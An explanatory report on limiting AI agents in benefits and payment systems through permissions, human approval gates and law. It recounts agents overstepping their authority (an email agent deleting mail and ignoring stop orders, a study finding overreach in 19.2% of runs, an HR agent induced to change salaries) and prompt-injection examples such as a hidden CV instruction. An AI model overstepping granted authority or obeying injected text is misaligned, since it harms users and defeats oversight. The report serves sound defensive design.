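# Limiting What AI Agents May Do in Record, Payment and Benefits Systems, and Requiring Human Authorisation

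## AI agents, administrative systems and the two kinds of limit

An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions in other software. An administrative system is software that holds official records, moves money or determines entitlements, such as a payroll, a land register or a benefits database. When an organisation connects an agent to an administrative system, the agent can do much of what a clerk does, including opening a case, altering an entry or sending a payment. The organisation can limit the agent with permissions, which determine what actions it can take at all, and with gates, which block some of those actions until a named person has authorised them.

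Governments already use software for this kind of work. US states are moving agents from trials into everyday public services, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026), and the Kansas Department of Labor now leaves some adjudication to software so that its staff can concentrate on cases that need judgement. Canadian departments use AI to process recalculations of Employment Insurance claims and to speed up routine applications for work permits and passports, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026). It is unclear how many of these systems are agents in the strict sense, and some may be much simpler programs.

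### How an agent acts

The example throughout is an invented benefits office. Its agent handles the letters and forms in which claimants report changes of circumstances, such as moving house, finding work or losing a member of the household. The agent can read a case file, draft a letter, update an address and change the bank account into which the office pays. It can also change an award (the weekly amount due), release a back payment (money owed for past weeks) and raise an overpayment debt (a demand for money paid out in error).

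Suppose a claimant writes that her adult son moved out four weeks ago. Software around the model puts her letter into the model's input, together with the office's instructions and a description of the available tools. The model produces text that includes a tool call, which is a single request to other software to read or do something. The first call here would probably open her case file. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the input. The model processes the longer input and makes another call. Later calls lower her award, then record a debt for the four weeks of overpayment, then produce a letter explaining both. This loop ends when the model stops making tool calls or the surrounding software cuts it off.

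The model writes requests and other software carries them out, so the model never accesses the database directly. The office can refuse or delay an action before the software executes it, and both kinds of limit depend on this.

Benefits offices have used fixed-rule automation for decades. A programmer writes a rule, such as subtracting a set amount if one adult leaves the household. The same input always gives the same output, and an auditor can read the rule. But such a program needs its facts entered in set fields and cannot process a free-form letter. An AI agent can process the letter, but nobody has written down its steps beforehand. Six security agencies warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* that even identical prompts can lead to different actions, because the model's output has a random element and the surrounding context varies.

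A chatbot runs on the same kind of model as an agent, but its output goes to a person, who can ignore it. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* likewise distinguishes generative AI, which can describe what someone ought to do, from agentic AI, which can try to do it. In practice the difference is one of degree, which the guide illustrates with four levels of booking a meeting. At the lowest level, software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the highest, the system monitors everyone's calendar and reschedules within set limits, passing only the exceptions to a person.

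### Why administrative systems are less forgiving

An agent's entry in an administrative system may take effect at once, whereas a programmer can usually discard an agent's code before anyone runs it. Sometimes the entry is itself the legal act. When the benefits office's agent changes an award, the claimant's entitlement may change with it, and the time limit for an appeal may start.

Payments raise a different difficulty because the money leaves the organisation. Suppose the agent changes a bank account because of a forged letter and then releases a back payment. The office can correct its own record in a minute, but it needs another bank's help to recover the money, and by then the account may be empty.

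An agent may also repeat the same mistake many times. Suppose it reads numeric dates month first, so that 03/06, which a claimant means as 3 June, becomes 6 March. It then starts the overpayment almost thirteen weeks too early, and at £40 a week the debt is about £500 too high. More than a third of the dates in a year can be misread this way. A tired caseworker would make this mistake now and then, but the agent may make it in every such letter, across thousands of cases, until somebody notices. The Government of Canada has the same concern about bulk updates and mass emails, where a small mistake can grow quickly.

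The claimant is often the person best placed to notice an error, but she sees only a letter with a figure in it. She cannot see the date the agent used, or even that an agent was involved. The office may also have trouble finding the cause. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which several agents work together to approve payments or update records and get the result wrong. Because each agent made a small part of the decision and the logs are fragmented, investigators struggle to tell which component or design choice caused the error.

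The actions that matter most are consequential actions, meaning those that change someone's money, rights, record or access to a service, or that are hard to reverse.

### Permissions and gates

A permission is a technical right to perform a specific operation on specific data, enforced by software outside the agent. If the agent has no permission to write to the bank-account field, no letter, instruction or mistake can make it change a bank account through that field. A gate is a point at which an action cannot run until a named person, the reviewer, authorises it. For example, the agent prepares a new award, which waits until the reviewer authorises or refuses it.

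Neither idea began with AI. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined a permission as a particular form of access, such as the right to read or the right to write. Its glossary also defined a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which allows for human judgement about whether the access is needed. A gate is much the same thing as a prescript, though that word is now rare.

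Human approval gates are not enough on their own when an agent has permissions it does not need. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) reports a 2025 test disclosed by the chief technology officer of ServiceNow, a workplace software company. In the test, staff got one of the company's own agents, built for routine personnel requests, to change employees' salaries. Such an agent may need to read salaries, but it does not need to change them. A gate on salary changes would have helped only if a reviewer caught every bad request, among requests the agent should never have been able to make. Removing the agent's permission to change salaries prevents this without anyone having to review each request.

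*Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after staff and contract cuts. Rojas wanted agents with "minimal privileges, minimal role" that do the work and report back, and only on a well-defended network. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, spoke in favour of keeping people in the loop. Rojas has a good argument for cutting permissions until few actions need a reviewer, but a much weaker one for removing the reviewer from the remaining actions, because a debt raised in error is still an error when staff are short.

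A permission to change awards allows ruinous changes as well as correct ones, and the benefits office cannot withdraw it without preventing the agent from doing much of its intended work. Cross therefore goes too far in concluding from the salary test that permissions alone set an agent's security boundary.

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, met this difficulty in February 2026. Yue connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email and told it to suggest messages to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This setup had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was far bigger, and the software seems to have lost the instruction to wait when it condensed the mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent started deleting messages. Yue ordered it from her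 phone to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer.

Yue could not have set the limit she wanted through permissions, because she was willing to have the agent delete mail, but only later, and only the messages she had approved. She needed a gate and had reason to think she had one, but it existed only as a sentence in the agent's input, which the agent could lose. If the mail software had blocked each deletion until she confirmed it, the agent could not have deleted anything without her approval, even after losing that sentence. Lapses of this general kind are common enough to plan for. SmarterArticles also reports an October 2026 study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of cases, over thousands of test runs. The rate in a benefits office could be much higher or lower.

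### Four terms from security and banking

**Least privilege** is the rule that an agent holds only the permissions its current task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Saltzer and Schroeder proposed it in 1975 for every program and every user, chiefly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. In the benefits office, an agent should not be able to release a payment while it is drafting a letter about a new address.

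**Maker-checker** is the banking rule that whoever prepares a transaction may not also authorise it. One clerk enters the transfer and another releases it. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same principle for computing and traced it to a remark by Roger Needham in 1973. They argued that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust can then open it. When an agent is the maker, the reviewer who approves its actions is the checker. The rule gives no protection if the agent can also act under the reviewer's login.

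**Prompt injection** is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent mistakes for instructions. Willison (2025) credits the name to a post of 13 May 2022 by a user called himbodhisattva. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) publicised an early example by Riley Goodside, who asked OpenAI's GPT-3 model to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore that request and print a taunt, and the model did so. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an office example in which a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV for the model to approve it for interview.

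Databases were once vulnerable to a similar attack, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Engineers fixed this by making databases handle commands and data separately. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and distrusts any product whose makers promise to stop it. Anyone who can post a letter to the benefits office can put words into the agent's input.

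A **confused deputy** is a trusted program induced to use its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates other programs, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost. Hardy explains that the compiler held authority from two sources, its owner and its user, and had no way to keep the two apart.

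Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a separate token for each file, so that the user's request could draw only on the user's authority. An agent is a harder case because the claimant's words and the office's instructions reach the language model as one stream of text, which is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises putting ordinary, rule-bound safeguards around the model and judging the danger by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. If the benefits office's agent can change a bank account and release a back payment while it reads incoming post, the office has to ask what would happen if anyone who sent it a letter could do both.

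### The two main official texts

Six cyber security agencies from five countries published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. They are the Australian Signals Directorate, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also advise organisations to extend access in steps, assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and put resilience, reversibility and the containment of damage ahead of efficiency. For repetitive tasks, the agencies suggest considering other solutions, which may include getting rid of the process.

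By restricting agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, the agencies probably mean that an agent should do nothing beyond low-risk work on its own authority, though they do not say so explicitly. They also tell organisations to have a person approve high-impact actions before an agent carries them out, which would be odd advice if agents were never to take such actions. Taken literally, the restriction would rule out almost everything the benefits office wants, if only because the case files are sensitive.

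The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat issued the Canadian guide for federal public servants in the same month. The guide is based on two principles. Bounded autonomy means tight, explicit limits on an agent's data, tools, permissions and scope. Recoverability means that staff can pause or stop the agent and return quickly to a safe state. The Government of Canada advises that, in many federal settings, agents work best in narrow internal workflows with limited permissions, while accountable public servants make the final decisions and authorise consequential actions. It also recommends that technical constraints and human checks complement each other.

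The Canadian text is closer to the benefits office's problem and gives the office more discretion. Its suggested uses include checking applications for completeness against eligibility rules, retrieving the relevant files and passing doubtful cases to a human decision-maker. An agent that reads case files and drafts letters fits that description. Once the same agent can also change an award or raise a debt, the office has to decide which public servant will authorise the change, and when.

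## Listing the agent's possible actions and sorting them by consequence

Before the benefits office can decide who authorises what, it needs a list of everything its agent could do. The seven actions it has in mind are an incomplete list. If someone copied the agent's login from a caseworker's, it probably also allows the agent to close a claim, merge two claimants' records or delete a scanned letter. Nobody wants the agent to do these things, but a misreading or a forged letter could still lead it to try.

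### Listing operations and their effects

The Australian Government advises its agencies to list every tool, interface and resource their agents will use, and to specify how agents may use each tool. The advice is in the agentic AI addendum to the government's technical standard for AI, which the Digital Transformation Agency published in June 2026. Such a list covers only intended use. The office also needs to know what else its agents could do, so someone has to go through each login and key an agent holds and write down every operation it permits.

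The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only once, at launch. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can change contracts and approve payments. A list of the agent's intended uses would probably have included approving payments but not changing contracts.

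The list is longest for an agent that operates a computer by scrolling, clicking and typing. Such an agent can do anything a person could do with the same computer and browser, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The office would have to list every button on every screen the agent's login can open, which is a good reason to connect the agent through a few narrow tools instead.

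The list also needs to record what else each operation triggers. The Government of Canada gives a hypothetical example of an agent that drafts replies to clients and routes their cases. The agent was only supposed to draft, but some reply and routing actions in the ticketing system automatically mark a ticket as resolved, and during a surge of work the agent began closing tickets this way. Some clients got incomplete service, and staff had to reopen their cases.

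The Canadian guide then retells the story with proper safeguards. The agent runs in a "draft only" mode and cannot change a ticket's status, yet it still triggers closures during the surge, and staff detect and reverse them. The most likely explanation is that the ticketing system changed the status automatically in response to some action the agent was still permitted to take. The guide rightly counts this as a success for monitoring, but a complete inventory of the agent's possible actions could have prevented the closures.

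The benefits office could have the same problem with addresses. If a claimant moves to an area with a different limit on rent support, the software may recalculate her award as soon as the new address is entered. An agent with permission to update addresses would then also be changing awards. The surest way to find such effects is to run each operation in a test copy of the system, wait a day in case an overnight job makes further changes, and compare the records before and after. The office should repeat these tests whenever the supplier updates the software.

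Even operations that look like reading need checking. Waghmare and Sufi (*Can You Undo It?*, 2026) compiled a draft register of 536 tools for agents, each labelled by how reversible its effects are. An AI assistant that suggested ratings for some of these tools rated a browser search tool as having no effect because it missed an option that names an output file. Waghmare and Sufi also warn that a database query beginning with SELECT, the usual command for reading, may call functions that do more than read.

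### Sorting the seven actions

The office then asks the same questions about every action on the list. How much harm would a wrong action do, and to how many people? How likely is the agent to get it wrong, and how soon would somebody notice? Can the office reverse the action, and at whose cost?

The likelihood of an error depends on the input as well as the agent. Copying a new address from a form is easier than working out from a rambling letter when a son moved out. IMDA lists this kind of complexity among the factors that make errors more likely, along with the agent's freedom to choose its own steps and its exposure to outside systems. The benefits office's agent is similarly exposed because it constantly reads letters from outside the office.

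Some errors are noticed quickly, such as a missing payment, which the claimant will probably report within days. An inflated debt can go unnoticed for much longer, and an overpayment can continue for years, after which the claimant may have to repay it.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility as the most important of five criteria for deciding how far to automate an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". This is right, but the claimant may bear that cost. If the office wrongly cuts her award and restores it six weeks later with arrears, its books balance, even though she may have borrowed at high interest to pay her rent in the meantime.

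Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for calling an action restorable. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever acted must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Most changes to a benefits award fail the last condition as soon as the letter notifying the claimant goes out.

With these answers, the office can put each action into one of four classes. A free action runs without anyone's approval. A free but logged action does too, but the audit log records it in enough detail to check later, and a colleague checks a sample. A gated action runs only if a reviewer approves it. The agent has no permission to take a barred action. The Government of Canada wants a log of everything an agent does, so in practice free actions and logged ones differ mainly in whether anyone looks at the entries.

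| Action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter | Free | A draft has no effect until someone sends it, provided that saving it does not also send it or close the case. |
| Read a case file | Free but logged | Reading changes nothing, but the file is sensitive and the office may need to find out who opened it. |
| Update an address | Free but logged | Errors should be rare and easy to correct, and a notice to the old address will expose many of them. Gated if the software recalculates the award. |
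| Change an award | Gated | A wrong cut can leave someone unable to pay the rent within weeks. |
| Release a back payment | Gated | The money leaves the office and may not come back. |
| Raise an overpayment debt | Gated | The claimant may repay money she does not owe, and she will struggle to spot the error. |
| Change a bank account | Barred | A forged letter could redirect every later payment, and a reviewer would see the same forgery. |

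Requiring human approval for the agent's changes of bank account, instead of barring them, only helps if the reviewer can see something the agent missed, and a good forged letter looks convincing to the reviewer too. The office loses little by barring the agent from making these changes, because claimants can change their account through a channel that checks their identity.

Operations that nobody has sorted yet, such as merging two records, should start out barred. IMDA likewise suggests refusing by default any new kind of action that has no approval policy. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a more permissive arrangement, in which software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends everything else to a person. This is more convenient, but a reviewer asked to approve merging two claimants' records has no procedure for judging the request.

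IMDA also describes how the company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests before handing them to an agent. Dayos scored each type of request on how serious a mistake would be, whether it could be reversed and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles about 60% of requests alone, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

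Dayos classes password resets as fully reversible, which is doubtful because an impostor who obtains one can read everything in the account before anyone reverses it. The agent asks the user to confirm its proposal, but this doesn't help if the user is the impostor. Waghmare and Sufi put credential changes in a class where the agent has to ask every time.

### When a gate pays for itself

Gates cost money, and a simple sum shows when one is worth having. Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, L the average loss from a wrong action, d the share of wrong actions the reviewer catches (one minus the miss rate) and c the cost of each review. Without a gate, the expected loss per action is p × L. With a gate, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but the office pays c every time. The gate therefore pays when

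p × L > p × (1 − d) × L + c

which simplifies to

**p × d × L > c**

Suppose the agent gets 1% of overpayment debts wrong, and each wrong debt costs £2,000 on average, including the claimant's losses and staff time spent on appeals. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors, and each review costs £4. Review then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.6 × £2,000 = £12 per debt, before subtracting its £4 cost. Over 10,000 debts, the agent makes 100 errors, which would cost £200,000 without review. Reviewing every debt costs £40,000 and stops 60 of the errors, which saves £120,000, but the other 40 still reach claimants.

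A review costs more than the reviewer's wages. Five minutes at £30 an hour comes to £2.50, and the delay might cost another 50p. If reviewers also refuse 2% of correct debts, and each wrong refusal costs £50 to sort out, that adds about £1.

With these figures, the gate would cost more than it saved if the agent's error rate fell below one in 300, or if reviewers caught fewer than one error in five. The office can estimate the error rate by having caseworkers redo a sample of cases. The catch rate is harder to measure, because somebody has to plant errors and count how many the reviewers stop. The 60% used here is only an assumption. For address updates, where an average error might cost £50, the same gate would save 30p for each £4 spent.

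*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of this sum. For each proposed action, its software picks the response with the lowest total of remaining expected harm and cost. The possible responses include running the action directly, verifying it first, trying it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) and asking a person.

A simulation of 20 runs, each with 120,000 actions, compared this method with other rules. When the checks went to the actions most likely to be wrong, 14.75% of tasks included at least one seriously harmful error. The method reduced this to 7.02% with the same amount of computing. Ranking actions by probability of error times consequence gave a slightly lower rate, 5.82%, but sent 12.6% of actions to a person instead of 8.7%.

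Zhang and colleagues assumed that human approval removes 96% of errors, which is far more optimistic than the 60% above, so the exact percentages mean little for a real office, but the ranking is more useful. If the benefits office required approval for whatever its agent was least sure about, reviewers would spend their time on smudged addresses, while incorrect debts that the agent was confident about would go through without review.

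### What the sum leaves out

Some of a claimant's possible losses can't sensibly be valued in money, such as losing the chance to respond before the office takes money from her. If the law reserves a decision for a person, the office must keep the human authorisation step even when it costs more than it saves.

An average can also hide that some groups suffer more errors than others. An error rate of 1% could mean 0.5% for most claimants and 5% for the one in nine who write in a second language. The Government of Canada warns of unfairness in decisions that affect rights, finances or access to services, and asks departments to check whether outcomes differ between groups.

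An office will also be tempted to estimate its error rate from complaints and appeals, but many people do not complain, perhaps because they are ill or assume the office is right. If only one in five people with a wrong debt appeals, a true error rate of 1% appears as 0.2% in the office's records, and the gate seems to save only £2.40 for every £4 spent. If the office then removes the gate, most of the people this harms will never appear in its figures. Checking a random sample of cases avoids this problem because it does not depend on complaints.

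Finally, the sum works best when errors are scattered, but errors from misread dates would follow a pattern. A reviewer may spot the pattern early, allowing the office to stop the agent and avoid all the later errors, or may find each debt plausible and approve them all. An average catch rate of 60% describes neither outcome. The Government of Canada recommends limits on how often an agent can act, which reduce the harm whether or not the reviewer notices the pattern. If the agent can raise at most 50 debts a day, an error that goes undetected for a week affects a few hundred people rather than several thousand.

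### How the official tests differ

The Government of Canada has the strictest test for when a gate is necessary. It asks for a review or confirmation step whenever an agent's action would send, publish, approve, spend or update a record, unless the expected impact is "demonstrably low" and the action is also "trivially reversible".

This test would require human authorisation for every change in the table that the office has not barred. That probably includes address updates, because a misdirected letter reveals the claimant's affairs to whoever opens it. To let the agent update addresses without authorisation, the office would need figures showing that notices sent to the old address expose errors before the next letter goes out.

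The Australian Government is more permissive, accepting either a human in the loop or a human on the loop. Its introduction to the addendum describes a human on the loop as a person who observes an autonomous system and intervenes when needed. For irreversible or high-risk actions, it lists "human intervention processes" among the measures agencies should have.

This phrase could mean that a person must approve an action beforehand, or only that a person can step in. The difference is large for payments, because someone watching a screen cannot stop a payment that takes a second. IMDA also warns that agents' speed makes it hard to catch unauthorised actions before they do harm. Approval beforehand is the safer reading, and the Australian advice to maintain approvals for "high-impact tools" gives it some support.

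The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to class actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to choose safeguards to match. They let each organisation set its own thresholds, but insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs approval. Some products let the agent decide. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Microsoft's Agent Framework supports having the agent ask for help when its confidence falls below a threshold. This may be useful as an extra safeguard, but it is a poor substitute for required approval, because an agent that misreads a date may still be confident.

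Unlike the other governments, IMDA gives examples instead of criteria. Its list of actions that may need approval includes editing sensitive data, permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications, so an office that applied the list literally would require approval for every outgoing letter.

The Canadian test suits a benefits office best because it requires human authorisation by default and evidence to remove that requirement. An office that only has to class its actions by risk can rate a wrong debt as "moderate" and add no further check. Under the Canadian test, staff will have a lot to review, at least until the office has good figures on its agent's errors. These tests may also change soon. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre issued interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, and formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's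 *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

### How sorting goes wrong

An agent's actions have to be sorted by what each tool call would do, including which field it changes and by how much, and not just by which tool it uses. A benefits system, for example, may have a single "update case" tool that can correct a phone number or cut an award. If the office requires approval for every use of this tool, reviewers will have to approve every phone number correction, but if it requires none, the agent will change awards without anyone's approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* lists several products, including LangChain and ChatGPT Actions, that tie approval to the tool and not to the literal command.

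Many tools carry hints from their makers about whether the tool only reads data or can also destroy it, but these hints are not a reliable way to sort actions by consequence. Waghmare and Sufi compared the hints with their own draft labels for 481 tools and found differences for 118. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether the agent would need approval. Of these, 20 would need approval only under the draft labels, and 41 only under the hints.

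Their own labels are not settled either. When Sufi re-rated a sample of the tools with an AI assistant's help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the others were stricter. An office should probably have two people sort its actions separately and then compare their reasons. It should also avoid splitting actions too finely, because someone has to keep the classification up to date.

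An office can also sort every action correctly and still miss a harmful combination. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that permissions that look harmless individually can together create a risk that reviewing each one separately would miss. Parisel offers a mathematical framework and a worked example but no test on real systems. Still, it is easy to construct a case in the benefits office.

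Suppose a fraudster writes in a claimant's name and gives a new address. The agent updates the record, which it may do without human authorisation. Weeks later, the office posts a routine letter to that address with the claimant's reference number and the amount of her award. The fraudster rings the office, uses these details to pass the identity check and gets a caseworker to change the bank account. The agent did not change the bank details, and every step looked ordinary. The notice to the old address is the only safeguard in the table that might have stopped the fraud, and the claimant would not see it if she were in hospital.

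A threshold on each payment does not limit the total an agent can pay without review. If back payments under £100 do not need human authorisation, an agent can release £1,980 in twenty payments of £99. The office should therefore set limits on the total per claimant and per day, as well as on each payment.

A more general remedy is to keep a running total of risk over a whole task and require extra checks once the total reaches a budget. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, this raised the share of tasks with a seriously harmful error from 7.02% to 11.82% with the same amount of computing, because once the budget was used up, checks were diverted to low-risk actions late in the task. A running total also cannot detect a fraud whose steps each carry almost no risk.

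Rules about particular sequences of actions look more promising. Waghmare and Sufi tested one on 2,158 recorded runs of an agent. Once the agent has read any data, the rule requires approval before it uses a tool that could send data outside, unless the destination is on an approved list. In the 29 successful attacks where they could identify the harmful action, this rule would have required approval for that action in all 29, and a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes would have done so in 18. The sequence rule added only nine approval requests over 1,209 ordinary runs.

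All 11 extra catches came from treating web browsing as a way for data to leak out, so an agent without web access would gain much less. The benefits office needs a rule for its own sequence. It could flag every claim whose address changed in the past eight weeks and show the flag to any caseworker about to change the bank account.

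## What the law reserves for a human decision-maker

A statute usually gives a minister or the head of an agency the power to change an award, and that person acts through officials. The benefits office needs to know whether software may exercise that power too and, if not, what an official must do before the decision counts as the official's own.

### Who holds the power to decide

Some legislatures allow computers to make benefit decisions. Section 2 of the UK's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make the Secretary of State's benefit decisions, as long as an officer is responsible for its operation. Australia's social security legislation treats a decision by a computer program under the Secretary's control as the Secretary's own. Germany's social code lets an authority issue a fully automated benefit decision unless there is reason for an official to handle the case.

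All three provisions are older than today's AI agents, and their drafters probably had fixed-rule programs in mind. An agent runs on a computer, but a court might hesitate to apply the provisions to a program whose steps nobody wrote down. Permission to automate also does not make a wrong calculation lawful. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, raised unlawful debts calculated from averaged incomes.

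Even when a statute doesn't mention computers, a decision under it may require a person to have reached a conclusion. An Australian tax official used a template to generate a letter that seemed to release a taxpayer from interest on his debt. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three appeal judges held that the letter recorded no decision, because nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest. The third judge dissented, partly because automation was already changing how officials make decisions. On the majority's reasoning, a letter from a benefits office's AI agent telling a claimant that she owes nothing might not bind the office.

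### The European Union: automated decisions and SCHUFA

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a default prohibition by giving people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, decisions made with the person's explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Only the last exception is much use to a benefits office, because a claimant who needs the money can hardly refuse consent. The German provision falls under that exception. The rules are stricter still for sensitive data, such as the health records in disability benefit files.

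A decision falls outside Article 22 if a person really takes it, even after reading a machine's proposal. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this boundary in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what it held on her. It gave her the score and a rough outline of the method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

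The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this arrangement. If the lender alone made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score, and the lender could not explain it because it lacked the information. The CJEU closed the gap by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes the evidence for this reliance: a poor score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

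The ruling stretches the meaning of "decision". According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, it is less than clear that a score can be a decision, and SCHUFA itself neither granted nor refused any loans. The argument about a gap in legal protection also applies poorly to a benefits office, because the agent and the reviewer work for the same organisation, which has to answer for both. But the point about reliance applies easily. If a score can be the decision even though a bank formally grants or refuses the loan, so can an agent's proposed award that an official formally approves.

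The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, so an office should check the current text before it relies on the details.

### The European Union: the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Annex III, these include AI that public authorities use to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" essential benefits, which covers both changes to awards and debts from overpayments.

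Adding a reviewer does not take the agent out of this class. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, treats a system that recommends unemployment benefits to a case handler as high-risk. It also treats a chatbot as high-risk if it gives the handler legal answers about a particular claimant's case, but exempts one that only reports facts such as the claimant's age. A tool that summarises medical reports is also exempt, provided the handler must review the relevant information in the reports themselves. The benefits office could use the same exemption by limiting its agent to summarising letters, but caseworkers would then have to check the letters themselves, which would remove much of the saving.

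According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that overseers can understand its limits, override or reverse its output and stop it safely. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

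None of this requires a person to approve each award. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The drafters evidently knew how to require prior approval but did not do so for benefits.

These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, partly because technical standards were lacking. According to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first harmonised standard under the Act only in October 2026.

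If an office starts using its agent before December 2027, the Act will apply only once the agent's design changes significantly, or from 2 August 2030 at the latest if the agent is intended for public authorities. Suppliers often replace the language models inside their products, and it is unsettled whether a new model counts as a significant design change, so an office would be unwise to plan on the 2030 date. In December 2026, the GDPR is the main EU limit on what the agent may decide alone.

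### The United Kingdom

The UK inherited Article 22, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which have applied since February 2026. These allow software alone to make most significant decisions, provided that the organisation tells the person about the decision and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The old restriction now applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data. Software may still make those alone if the law authorises the decision and there is a substantial public interest, and decisions about a disability benefit could well meet both conditions.

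Unlike the EU text, Article 22A also defines a solely automated decision as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision results from profiling, meaning automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers may specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count.

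The change moves human involvement from before the decision to after it. A claimant whose award the agent has wrongly cut can demand that an official review the decision, but she must first notice the error, and by then she has already lost the money.

### Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and covers software that assists or replaces an official's judgement. A department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which produces one of four impact levels, from Level I (little or no impact, brief and reversible) to Level IV (very high impact, irreversible). The system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

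The level therefore depends largely on how the department answers. If it describes a cut in an award as moderate and short-lived, because it can repay the missing money later, the cut may be rated Level II and need no reviewer. The same cut might reach Level III if the department counts the claimant's rent arrears and the loan she took out. The department has to publish the result, which gives outsiders some chance to object.

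The Canadian guide has a stricter test than the Directive for when human authorisation is necessary, but only the Directive is binding. The Government of Canada also wants legal reviews to identify where an agent would be inappropriate because nobody can fully undo its actions.

### The United States

The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a White House budget office memorandum known as OMB M-25-21, governs federal agencies' own use of AI. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with legal or significant effects on, among other things, someone's rights or access to services. It presumes that AI is high-impact when used to decide continued eligibility for benefits or to impose penalties on claimants. AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the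 decision, so an agency cannot avoid the rules by adding a reviewer.

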